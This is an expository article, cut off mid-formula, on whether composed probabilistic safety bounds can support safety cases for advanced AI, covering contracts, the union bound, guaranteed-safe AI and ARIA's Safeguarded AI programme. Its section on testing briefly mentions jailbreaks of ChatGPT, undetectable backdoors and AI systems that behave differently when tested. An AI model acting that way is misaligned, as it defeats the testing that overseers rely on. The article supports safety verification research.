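# Whether composed probabilistic guarantees can carry weight in safety arguments for advanced AI

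## What is a composed probabilistic guarantee?

A composed probabilistic guarantee is an upper limit on how often a whole system fails, derived from separate limits on how often its parts fail. Engineers use one when a system is too large or too opaque to analyse as a whole. Much of the method comes from research on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, such as a car or a drone. Some researchers now want safety claims about advanced AI to rest partly on these guarantees, while others doubt that the guarantees can support such claims.

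Suppose a car must brake by itself when it comes too close to the vehicle ahead. Its software is a pipeline in which perception estimates the distance from sensor readings, planning decides whether to brake, and control carries out the decision. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for verifying systems with learned parts, builds a simplified version of this car and calls the last two parts the "control system" and the "vehicle actuator".

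The same reasoning applies when monitors check the actions of an AI agent, a language model that acts on the world through software tools or a robot body. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical care-home robot. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed, and leave residents alone during rest periods. The language model writes a plan. One monitor compares the plan with the request and the house rules, another checks that the robot is cleared to work in the building's current state, and a fast third monitor limits the robot's speed and force while it moves.

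### Contracts and how they chain

A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Perception in the car might assume clear air and a lead vehicle wide enough for the radar, and guarantee a distance estimate within a stated error. Planning assumes an estimate that accurate and guarantees an order to brake fully whenever the estimated distance falls below a danger threshold. Control assumes that the order arrives and guarantees that the car slows by at least a stated amount.

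*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) defines contract satisfaction in terms of sets. A component satisfies a contract when M ∩ A ⊆ G, where M is the set of behaviours the component can show, A is the set the contract's assumption allows, and G is the set its guarantee allows. Nothing the component does outside A can break the contract, so a perception component that outputs nonsense in a snowstorm still satisfies a contract that assumes clear air. A contract is therefore useful only where something else ensures that its assumption holds.

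In chaining, each component's guarantee establishes what the next component assumes. Suppose the air is clear, the lead vehicle is wide enough, and no component breaks its contract during a single run of the car. Perception's guarantee then holds, so the distance estimate is accurate, as planning assumes. Planning therefore orders full braking in time, as control assumes, and the car slows. A final argument about speeds and distances shows that the car keeps its distance, which is the safety specification for the whole system. Vin and colleagues have a computer check a proof of that last step. Bensalem and colleagues arrange their monitors the same way, so that each layer's guarantee implies the next layer's assumption.

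By the same argument, if the outside assumptions held but the car still came too close, at least one component broke its contract on that run. So the probability of a system failure is at most the probability that at least one component breaks its contract.

The violation probability is the probability that a component breaks its contract, or that the system breaks its specification, on one run or in one hour. It is defined only for a given distribution of runs. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, include the distribution of the random inputs in the contract, so that a manufacturer can ask a supplier for a part that satisfies the contract on 90% of runs drawn from it. If the components' violation probabilities are added together, they must also refer to the same runs. In a self-driving car, the perception system's violation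 probability has to come from the situations that arise when that car drives with its own planner, because the way the car brakes changes what its sensors detect next.

A related term is the chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, rather than always. Li and colleagues write it as P{μ(v) ≤ 0} ≥ p, where μ(v) is a quantity that should stay at or below zero, such as the minimum safe gap minus the actual gap. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) distinguishes constraints on one condition at one moment from constraints on every condition over a whole mission. Staying safe with probability 99.9% over a year of driving is a much stricter requirement than being safe with probability 99.9% at one moment.

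### The union bound

The components' figures combine through the union bound (also known as Boole's inequality), under which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities.

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

The two-event bound, P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B), extends to three events if we treat "A or B" as a single event, which gives P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C). Repeating this step extends the bound to any number of events.

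The proof does not assume that the failures are independent. In terms of success, the rule is that if m components keep their contracts with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, they all do so with probability at least p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1). Bensalem and colleagues use this form for their three layers, where the lower bound is p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a study of chains of AI agents, that some pattern of dependence between the components attains the bound exactly, so the separate probabilities alone cannot give a better one. They also show that the guaranteed success rate drops to zero once the average reliability of the m components is 1 − 1/m or lower. For example, four components that each work 75% of the time yield no guarantee, so the method suits components that already fail rarely.

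How much the sum overestimates the true probability depends on how the failures overlap. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) works out the extremes. If violations never coincide, the sum is exact. If N equally likely violations always coincide, the true probability is only one Nth of the sum. If violations are independent, the sum is nearly exact. With a total risk budget of 1%, for example, the true probability is about 0.99%. With three components, the sum can exceed the real chance of a broken contract by a factor of three at most, which is a small drawback for a bound that requires no knowledge of dependence. The sum overestimates the chance of an accident somewhat further, because a broken contract need not end in one. For example, perception may misjudge the distance to a car that is far ahead.

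Control engineers also use the rule in reverse, to set a risk budget. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) starts from a permitted total risk and divides it among the individual constraints, not necessarily equally. A car maker that permits 3 failures in 1,000 runs might allow 2 for perception, which contains the difficult learned component, and half a failure each for planning and control.

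The discussion so far covers designs in which every component must work. In some monitoring schemes, by contrast, harm occurs only if the agent attempts it and every monitor misses it. Designers of these schemes want to multiply the small probabilities instead of adding them, which requires assumptions about dependence that the union bound does not need.

### Three components, one run and a thousand runs

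Suppose testing has shown, with 95% confidence, that perception breaks its contract on at most 1 run in 1,000, and separate tests have shown the same for planning and for control. The union bound then implies that the system violates its specification on at most 3 runs in 1,000, provided the outside assumptions hold.

The 95% confidence level describes the statistical procedure, not the car. If someone repeated the whole procedure many times, with fresh test runs each time, at least 95% of the bounds it produced would be true. Testing therefore has up to a 5% chance of producing a false bound for each component. The union bound applies to these errors too, so the chance that at least one of the three bounds is false is at most 15%, and confidence in the system bound is at least 85%. Vin and colleagues assume that separate pieces of evidence are independent and multiply the confidence levels,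 which here would give 0.95³, or 85.7%, an increase of less than one percentage point. A car maker who wants 95% confidence for the whole system can get it without assuming independence by requiring about 98.3% for each component.

The two numbers are easy to confuse. The 3 in 1,000 describes what may happen on the next run, while the 85% is the confidence that the 3 in 1,000 is right. If it is wrong, the two numbers don't limit how much worse the true rate could be.

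If the car makes 1,000 runs, adding up again bounds the probability of at least one violation by 1,000 × 0.003 = 3. This tells us nothing, since no probability exceeds 1, and the bound already passes 1 at 334 runs. A better calculation from the per-run limit alone wouldn't help, because that limit allows a violation to be certain over the thousand runs. For example, a fault that occurs in exactly three runs in every thousand, at unpredictable points, respects the limit of 3 in 1,000 for each run but guarantees a violation over the thousand.

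A better bound needs a premise about how the runs depend on each other. Suppose that on every run the violation probability is at most 0.003, whatever happened on earlier runs. The car then has at least a 0.997 probability of completing the first run without a violation, and the same holds for each later run if all the earlier ones were clean. The probability of no violation in all 1,000 runs is therefore at least 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, about 5%. This premise is weaker than independence, because earlier runs may influence later ones as long as the limit always holds, but it is stronger than a limit of 0.003 on each run taken by itself. The fault that always occurs in exactly three of the thousand runs does not satisfy it, because after 997 clean runs the next run is certain to have a violation.

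Five per cent is a lower bound. The true figure may be higher because the components are better than their bounds, or because violations cluster on a few bad days and leave most thousand-run stretches clean. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) attributes the weakness of step-by-step bounds on long missions to their neglect of this correlation over time. If each of N steps is safe with probability at least s, adding the failure probabilities guarantees a safe mission with probability at least 1 − N + Ns, so s must approach 1 as N grows to maintain the same guarantee.

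In the example, 95% safety over 1,000 runs requires a system violation probability of at most 5 in 100,000 per run. Split equally, that limit is about 1.7 in 100,000 per component, sixty times stricter than the 1 in 1,000 shown for each component. Almost all of the difficulty comes from the number of runs. The premise about earlier runs raises the system's limit only slightly, from 5 to about 5.1 in 100,000.

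### Proofs, proved probabilities and estimates

People use the word "guarantee" for statements of quite different strength. Bensalem and colleagues, for example, warn that by "guarantee" they mean a bound on a probability, not a deterministic proof. The braking car illustrates the range.

Vin and colleagues prove a statement like "Whenever the measured gap is below the threshold, the safety filter orders full braking" in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The result covers every run, however rare, and needs no probability or confidence level. But it applies only to the filter, so if the measured gap is wrong, the filter decides whether to brake using the wrong number.

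"If the sensor noise follows a normal distribution with this variance, the distance error exceeds one metre on at most 1 run in 1,000." This is also a theorem, but about a probability. Li and colleagues work through a case of the same form, in which they assume normally distributed disturbances so that they can turn a chance constraint into an ordinary inequality that a solver can check. The proof uses no sampling, so the result has no confidence level. The guarantee depends on the assumed distribution. If real sensor noise produces large errors more often than a normal distribution would, the theorem is still true, but the car is less safe than the bound implies.

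Some guarantees are estimated from test runs rather than derived from a model of the component, such as "Based on these test runs, with 95% confidence, perception breaks its contract on at most 1 run in 1,000." Testers draw runs at random, count violations, and apply a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion (Vin and colleagues use one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934). For a large learned network, this is often the only kind of guarantee available, because no one can describe how the network works precisely enough to prove much about it. The guarantee requires the test runs to be independent draws from the distribution the claim refers to.

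A composed guarantee usually mixes these kinds of evidence. In Vin and colleagues' car example, the braking filter is supported by a proof. Perception is supported by a proof in the conditions for which the sensor makers vouch for their products, and by simulated tests in the rest. The effect of the brakes is simply assumed to be at least 99% reliable, with 99.9% confidence, on the grounds that outside testing could establish this. The tool has to track which evidence supports which claim, because the final percentage doesn't show what went into it.

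Replacing an estimate with a proof improves the system bound. If planning in the three-component example had a proof instead of test results, it would add nothing to the risk or to the chance that the bound is wrong, and the system bound would improve to 2 in 1,000 at 90% confidence. That bound would still be an estimate, because it would depend on estimates for the other two components.

Even a proof applies directly only to a mathematical description. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which holds of a model, from an operational guarantee, which holds of the deployed machine. Getting from the first to the second requires assumptions. One example is that there is no distribution shift, meaning that what the system observes in use follows the same distribution as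 the data its developers used to train and calibrate the model.

### Safety cases and carrying weight

Such a number has to be useful in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and describes a document that engineers start when development begins and update until the system is decommissioned. A safety case has a top-level claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on public roads", supported by narrower claims, the reasoning that connects them, and, at the lowest level, test results, proofs and other evidence.

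*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the form to the most capable AI models and requires the top claim to be about outcomes. "The developer tested the model with the best available techniques" doesn't qualify, because it describes a process. The case must also include the conditions under which its argument is valid. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the aim as showing that deploying or operating the system poses no unacceptable risk.

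A composed guarantee supports one of the narrower claims in a safety case, such as the claim that the car violates its braking specification on at most 3 runs in 1,000. It carries weight if it changes how confident a careful reader should be in the top-level safety claim. Weight comes in degrees, and a correct guarantee can have none, as with the bound of 3 over a thousand runs. A rough test is to imagine the number ten times better or worse. If a careful reader's confidence in the top-level claim would not change, the number carries no weight and the case rests on other support.

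How much weight a guarantee can carry also depends on what its top claim covers. Three violations in 1,000 might be respectable for an emergency system that a driver needs once in several years, but the same figure could mean a violation every day for an agent that takes a thousand actions in a morning.

How much weight the guarantee carries also depends on whether the reader believes its conditions. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a certificate as a bound together with the assumptions it rests on and its scope, meaning the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the components are connected. They make no claim outside that scope. If the car maker retrains the perception network, the figure of 1 in 1,000 describes only the old network, and a careful reader will give the sum little weight until someone has tested the new one.

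## What does guaranteed-safe AI ask of such guarantees?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals that would require developers of powerful AI systems to supply a quantitative guarantee that their systems are safe. Its advocates agree that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee. They agree less on whether the guarantee may allow a small probability of harm. Composed bounds, like the 3 in 1,000 for the braking car, are useful only if some probability of harm is allowed.

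### Proof that harm is impossible

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out the strictest version in *Provably safe systems*. They want AI systems and the hardware that runs them to carry mathematical proofs that they cannot cause certain harms. A DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety, and a chip would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the chip's specification.

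Tegmark and Omohundro argue that society needs technology for which a safety proof exists. Their argument starts from the fact that a computer has only finitely many states. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. So if no proof exists that a program never leaks a password, some sequence of events must make it leak one. Ordinary users might never encounter that sequence, but a hostile AI system, or a hostile person using one, may well find it.

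The logical step holds for a mathematical description of a computer. However, the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not reveal a flaw. The practical step depends on who is trying to cause the failure. A violation probability is defined over a distribution of runs, but an attacker chooses which runs occur, and may need only one attempt to trigger a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a trillion runs. Anyone who expects capable attackers therefore has a reason to prefer a proof to a probability bound, however small.

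Tegmark and Omohundro propose that neural networks would do the learning, and AI tools would then extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification written by people. They do not expect to prove much about the networks directly. An untrusted AI system could search for the proof, because a small program can check the result. The checker for Metamath, a database of formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that many useful properties are easy to specify, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, in response to the objection that nobody knows how to specify "don't harm humans".

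Even this proposal allows for some probabilistic results, since its list of research problems includes tools for proving that the probabilities of a probabilistic program's bad outcomes stay below set limits. Such a result would be a theorem about a probability, like the one about normally distributed sensor noise.

### A definition that admits probability bounds

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, introduced the family's name and gave it a broader definition. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors. A guaranteed-safe system needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which shows how far the system meets the specification within the world model. The definition sets three criteria:

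- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of including too much.

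Formally, a specification is a function ψ(π, m) that returns a number between 0 and 1, where π is the system's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) and m is the world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted set. For the braking car, ψ could be the probability that the car keeps its distance, and the permitted set could be the range from 0.997 to 1.

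The world model may also return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. This matters most for people, whose behaviour nobody can predict well. An engineer could list the ways a pedestrian might move, without assigning them probabilities, and require the specification to hold for every one. Testing cannot do this, because a tester has to sample pedestrians' behaviour from some distribution.

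Dalrymple and colleagues allow the guarantee to take three forms. The first is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. The second is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning that the true probability within the world model never exceeds the bound. The third, for cases where neither is available or nobody can define the unwanted behaviour formally, is an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value with more computation. This estimate is much weaker than a sound bound, because convergence alone does not show how far off the estimate is when the computation stops.

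They also rank verifiers by the strength of what they deliver:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Tests that fill in a template at random, for wider coverage |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that uses only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | The same search, using the system's internal states as well |
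| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Level 6 combined with a search that starts where failures are most likely |
| 8 | Level 7, plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" holds that strong guarantees need Level 8, 9 or 10. It does not say where a composed bound from test runs belongs, and the answer depends on where the runs came from. If engineers drove a real car on real roads, there is no explicit world model, so the result falls outside the definition however good the statistics are. If they drew the runs at random from a simulator with a stated distribution of traffic and weather, the simulator can serve as the world model. The Clopper–Pearson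 formula then roughly meets the Level 8 requirement, because it bounds the failure probability after a finite number of runs.

A sampled bound fits Level 8 imperfectly, because the formula measures probability under the simulator's distribution, whereas Level 8 concerns the share of possible states that the verifier has covered. Plain random sampling also lacks the targeted search that Level 8 includes. A sampled bound cannot reach Level 9, which requires a sound bound, because it may turn out to be false. A weak Level 8 therefore seems the fairest placement. Dalrymple and colleagues do not rule out sampling in principle, since a footnote to their formal definition permits a verifier that uses random numbers.

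### The world model

A second scale ranks world models. At Level 0 there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. A Level 1 model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At Level 2, a machine-learned system generates probabilistic models of cause and effect, and people test the system by checking that it assigns enough probability to models they already trust, such as those in the scientific literature. Level 3 requires human experts to fully audit the causal models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws. Level 5 uses no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

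One system can mix levels. Engineers might prove properties of a sensor at Level 5 and settle for something weaker where people are involved. But a strong verifier does not make up for a weak model. If a Level 1 simulator leaves out black ice, a Level 9 proof inside it does not cover black ice. The most disputed part of the proposal is whether anyone can build an adequate model of a world with people in it. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, would keep many candidate models and weigh them by the evidence.

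Specifications are rated on their own scale, from Level 0 (no specification) to Level 7 (a specification that encodes everything people might want in every context). The braking rule would be at Level 3, which is for hand-written specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express. A bound for the car could therefore score well on all three scales without covering, for example, whether the car obeys traffic lights.

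### Why testing falls short

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests find real faults, but argue that passing them is weak evidence that a system is safe. Testers evaluated ChatGPT in great detail for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. Attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs.

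Even when the setting is not adversarial, a test result depends on conditions staying the same. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same conditions. A clean million miles supports that figure with only about 63% confidence, assuming failures occur independently at a constant rate. But if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the conclusion may no longer hold. Powerful AI is likely to create new situations, so they advise developers to assume that distribution shift will happen. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

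Dalrymple and colleagues draw a parallel with bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the value of theory but does not show that a comparable theory of learned systems is within reach. Dalrymple and colleagues also see ways to strengthen empirical bounds, for example by combining the failure rates of redundant components that fail independently.

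These objections also apply to most composed guarantees, since some of their bounds come from test runs. Running the tests in a world model makes their dependence on test conditions explicit, as a written assumption about traffic, weather and drivers. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as a benefit because a regulator can read the assumption and reject it. This is an advantage over leaving the assumption implicit in a dataset, although the written assumption may still be false.

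Learned components are hard to prove correct because often nobody can write down formally what they should do. For example, no one has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian against which to verify a vision network. Dalrymple and colleagues draw on Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022), who recommend starting with a specification for the whole system. "The car never comes within two metres of an obstacle" is a formal statement about positions, unlike "the network recognises obstacles correctly". The engineer then splits this requirement into smaller requirements on the car's parts. Because some parts have no specification, Seshia and colleagues propose techniques that infer both the division into parts and the contracts between them.

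For the braking car, such a method might work backwards from the required gap and find that the distance estimate must be accurate to within a metre when the lead vehicle is close, but can be much less accurate when it is far away. Perception then has a contract, even though nobody has defined what it means to see a car. The engineer now knows what to verify, but will usually still need testing to show that the network satisfies the contract.

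### The Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

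*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps an autonomous agent within agreed limits for a given application. AI models would help human experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit every change. Other AI models would search for a proof that the agent meets the specification, and a formally verified program would check the proof. Meanwhile, a training process would make the agent easier to verify.

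The guarantee he wanted has the form

P(the run is unsafe, given starting conditions C) ≤ p, for every C in I,

where I is an infinite family of plausible conditions in which the agent might find itself. This asks for more than a low failure rate in tests. A car that often fails in fog but rarely elsewhere can have a good average, because fog is rare. It would not meet Dalrymple's requirement, which applies to fog on its own.

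In one specification he gives as an example, the probability that someone is harmed with the AI controller in charge, but would not have been harmed if the controller had done nothing, must stay below 10⁻⁴. The comparison holds all other uncertain factors fixed, so accidents the controller had no part in are not counted.

The choice of baseline can exclude harms that a safety specification would be expected to cover. If the baseline is an emergency braking system that does nothing, the car hits the vehicle ahead in the baseline too. A failure to brake then harms nobody who would otherwise have been safe, so this specification covers only harms such as a rear-end collision after needless braking. To cover missed braking, the engineers would need a second specification or a different baseline, such as an attentive human driver.

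In a later revision, Dalrymple relaxed the standard of evidence. He accepted verifiers at Levels 7 to 9, including estimates that are correct only in the limit of infinite computation, provided that they incorporate adversarial training. He also wanted world models at Levels 2 to 4. Because he was unsure that AI could find the proofs, he explored certificates from randomised algorithms that are "probably approximately correct", meaning that the answer lies within a stated error with at least a stated probability. A sampled violation bound with a confidence level is similar. An auditor checks such a certificate by confirming that the random numbers came from a publicly verifiable source, which prevents developers from repeating the sampling until they get a favourable result.

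The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the machine-learning capabilities the programme needed would soon be developed without its help, so ARIA cancelled the search for a team to develop them. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

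ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of cyber-physical applications, which were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's public page, explains that progress had by then falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over from Dalrymple as director.

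The new thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It keeps the bound on harm relative to doing nothing as an example of a specification, but no longer gives a number. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need and a precedent. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA has funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. In September 2026 it opened a further call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a central partner will try to break the software.

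The change brings the programme closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro wanted. Security software faces deliberate attackers, and many of its properties are easy to state formally, so proof suits it better than a failure rate. But the cancelled machine-learning work was meant to produce, in simulation, a learned controller with probabilistic safety bounds that outperformed controllers without such bounds. Success in cybersecurity would show that proofs about code have become easier to produce, which would help with parts like the car's braking filter, but it would be little evidence about bounds for learned perception. Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, including systems in which a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller are certified together, but the programme ends in 2027.

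### How small would the bounds have to be?

The first criterion of Dalrymple and colleagues leaves society to decide what level of risk is acceptable. They suggest that a regulator could limit the yearly frequency of events of a given severity. Public comparisons set only a very loose upper limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, but proposes no acceptable figure.

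In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give one example of an explicit limit, a rule that the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y for others to choose. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, which say what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards, but harder to use.

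*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. These thresholds are proxies for risk and don't specify its likelihood or severity. The paper cites Caputo and colleagues (2025) and Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), among others, for work on quantitative risk tiers and on models of how particular harms would come about. It also finds that many developers judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline, and that they choose different baselines. The braking example shows how much this choice can matter.

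*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. That developer promises to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word. The assessment recommends setting a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as deaths or economic damage. A developer who states no tolerance is still operating with one, according to the assessment. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can say whether a bound of 3 in 1,000 or 3 in a billion is small enough.

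Dalrymple offers the figure of 10⁻⁴ only as an illustration and names no period of time, but it can give a sense of scale. If it applied to a single run, the braking car's bound of 3 in 1,000 would be thirty times too large, and each of three equal components could contribute at most about 3.3 in 100,000.

If the same limit applied to a whole year, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take 365,000 actions under it, so by the union bound each action could have a violation probability of about 3 in 10 billion. If a developer ran a million copies under one shared limit, the allowed probability per action would fall to about 3 in 10 million billion. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. Each guarantee then has to cover less time, but the risks of successive periods still add up over the year.

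A developer can ease the requirement by showing that most violations do no serious harm. If at most one violation in 1,000 led to the harm society wants to limit, the single agent's allowance would rise from 3 in 10 billion per action to 3 in 10 million. The developer would also need evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure, which may be harder to collect than evidence about the violations themselves because serious accidents are rare.

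## How are guarantees for learned components combined today?

Recent research has produced composed guarantees for a braking car, a drone flying beside a wall, an aircraft on a taxiway and a toy car climbing a hill. All four are simulated or modelled, and the bounds on their failure probability range from about 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 2. The difficult component is usually perception, and the methods differ mainly in how they obtain a probability for it.

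### Testing only where no proof applies

Vin and colleagues built their tool on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes. A Scenic program for the braking car specifies how the weather and the width of the vehicle ahead vary, which fixes the distribution of runs that every probability is defined over. The engineer adds the components and a contract for each one, and a simulator runs the scenes.

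The car measures the distance ahead with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees accurate readings if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser sensor's maker guarantees them if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because it lies between the radar and laser readings. A proof in Lean covers this step. Both conditions hold in 35% of scenes, so only the other 65% need testing.

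To join the two parts, the tool draws scenes from the whole distribution. It counts a scene as a success without simulating it if the weather and the vehicle ahead satisfy the conditions of the proof. It simulates the other scenes, adds any successes to the count, and applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to the total. Vin and colleagues call this a "weak merge".

Eight hours of testing produced 5,519 usable scenes, of which 1,876 needed no simulation, and 197 violations. This shows, with 99.9% confidence, that perception keeps its contract on at least 95.59% of runs. For the brakes, the case study assumes 99% reliability at the same confidence. The remaining contracts have a proof or an assumption that they always hold, so they add nothing to the risk. The union bound then gives

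95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%.

The car therefore violates its specification on at most 5.41% of runs. Multiplying the two confidence levels gives 99.8%.

For comparison, Vin and colleagues report that testing the car "as a monolith" for eight hours gives only 91.55% at the same confidence. But their appendix shows that this figure is also a composed bound. They tested perception over all scenes, which gave 92.55%, and then subtracted the same assumed 1% for the brakes. So the experiment compares two ways of testing perception, and does not show how either compares with testing the whole car.

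The counts in the appendix also cast some doubt on the size of the improvement. In the scenes without a proof, 197 of 3,643 simulated runs (5.4%) violated the perception contract. If the radar and laser kept their guarantees in the other scenes, about 3.6% of runs over all scenes should violate it. The test over all scenes found violations in 220 of 3,594 runs (6.1%), and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Either the simulated sensors broke guarantees that the proof assumes, or the two rounds of testing differed in some other way. If the true rate were 3.6%, testing every scene would have given a perception bound of about 95.4%, almost as high as the 95.59% from the weak merge.

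The second case study allows a fairer comparison. A drone flies along a wall in simulated wind and must stay at least a metre from the wall and the floor. It estimates its position from satellite navigation and from a camera combined with motion sensors. Vin and colleagues assume that when satellite reception is good and the wind is light, both estimates are accurate and the drone responds to commands as specified. These conditions hold in 53% of scenes. In eight hours, the tool simulated 1,738 flights in the remaining scenes and counted another 1,980, where the conditions held, without simulating them. It found no violations, which gives a lower bound of 99.81% on the probability of meeting the specification, at 99.9% confidence. In the same time, the researchers tested the whole drone on 1,752 flights from the full distribution and also found no violations, which gives a bound of 99.61%.

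Composition thus halves the bound on the violation probability, from 0.39% to 0.19%. When no flight fails, the bound is inversely proportional to the number of flights, and the assumed contracts let each simulated flight count as about two. To make the bound a hundred times smaller in this way, proofs and assumptions would have to cover 99% of the scenes.

The smaller bound also depends on more assumptions. Suppose one of the assumed contracts fails on 1 in 200 flights in good conditions, and the drone then hits the wall. These crashes alone would occur on about 0.27% of all flights, so the composed bound of 0.19% would be false. The composed analysis would not detect them, because its tool does not simulate flights in good conditions. Testing the whole drone could detect them, and the 0.39% bound from that testing could still be true.

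Neither case study contains a neural network. The simulated sensors add random errors to the true distance or position. The studies therefore show that the tool combines evidence correctly, but they give little information about how reliable a real perception network would be.

The method has practical advantages that the percentages don't measure. Engineers who retrain one component need to retest only that component. The proofs are also becoming faster to write. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the proofs for the car by hand, whereas Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Each theorem statement is generated from the contracts and Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

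### Chaining stretches of a journey

Engineers can also divide a run by time instead of by component. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed for an experimental system. TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline and its heading angle from a picture of the taxiway.

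The method replaces the network with a table of its errors. Watson and colleagues divide the aircraft's situation into 15 states, which combine five bands of sideways position with three of heading, and add an error state for anything more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. For each of the 15 states, they take labelled images and count how often the network reports each state. They make separate tables for bright and dark images because the network estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

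Together with the controller and the rules of motion, each table gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then analyses a "scenario", which here means 20 time steps in one kind of light. It computes two things. The vector b lists the probability of reaching the error state from each starting state, and the matrix A lists the probability of ending in each of the other states. Two scenarios in a row then have the error probabilities

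b₁ + A₁b₂.

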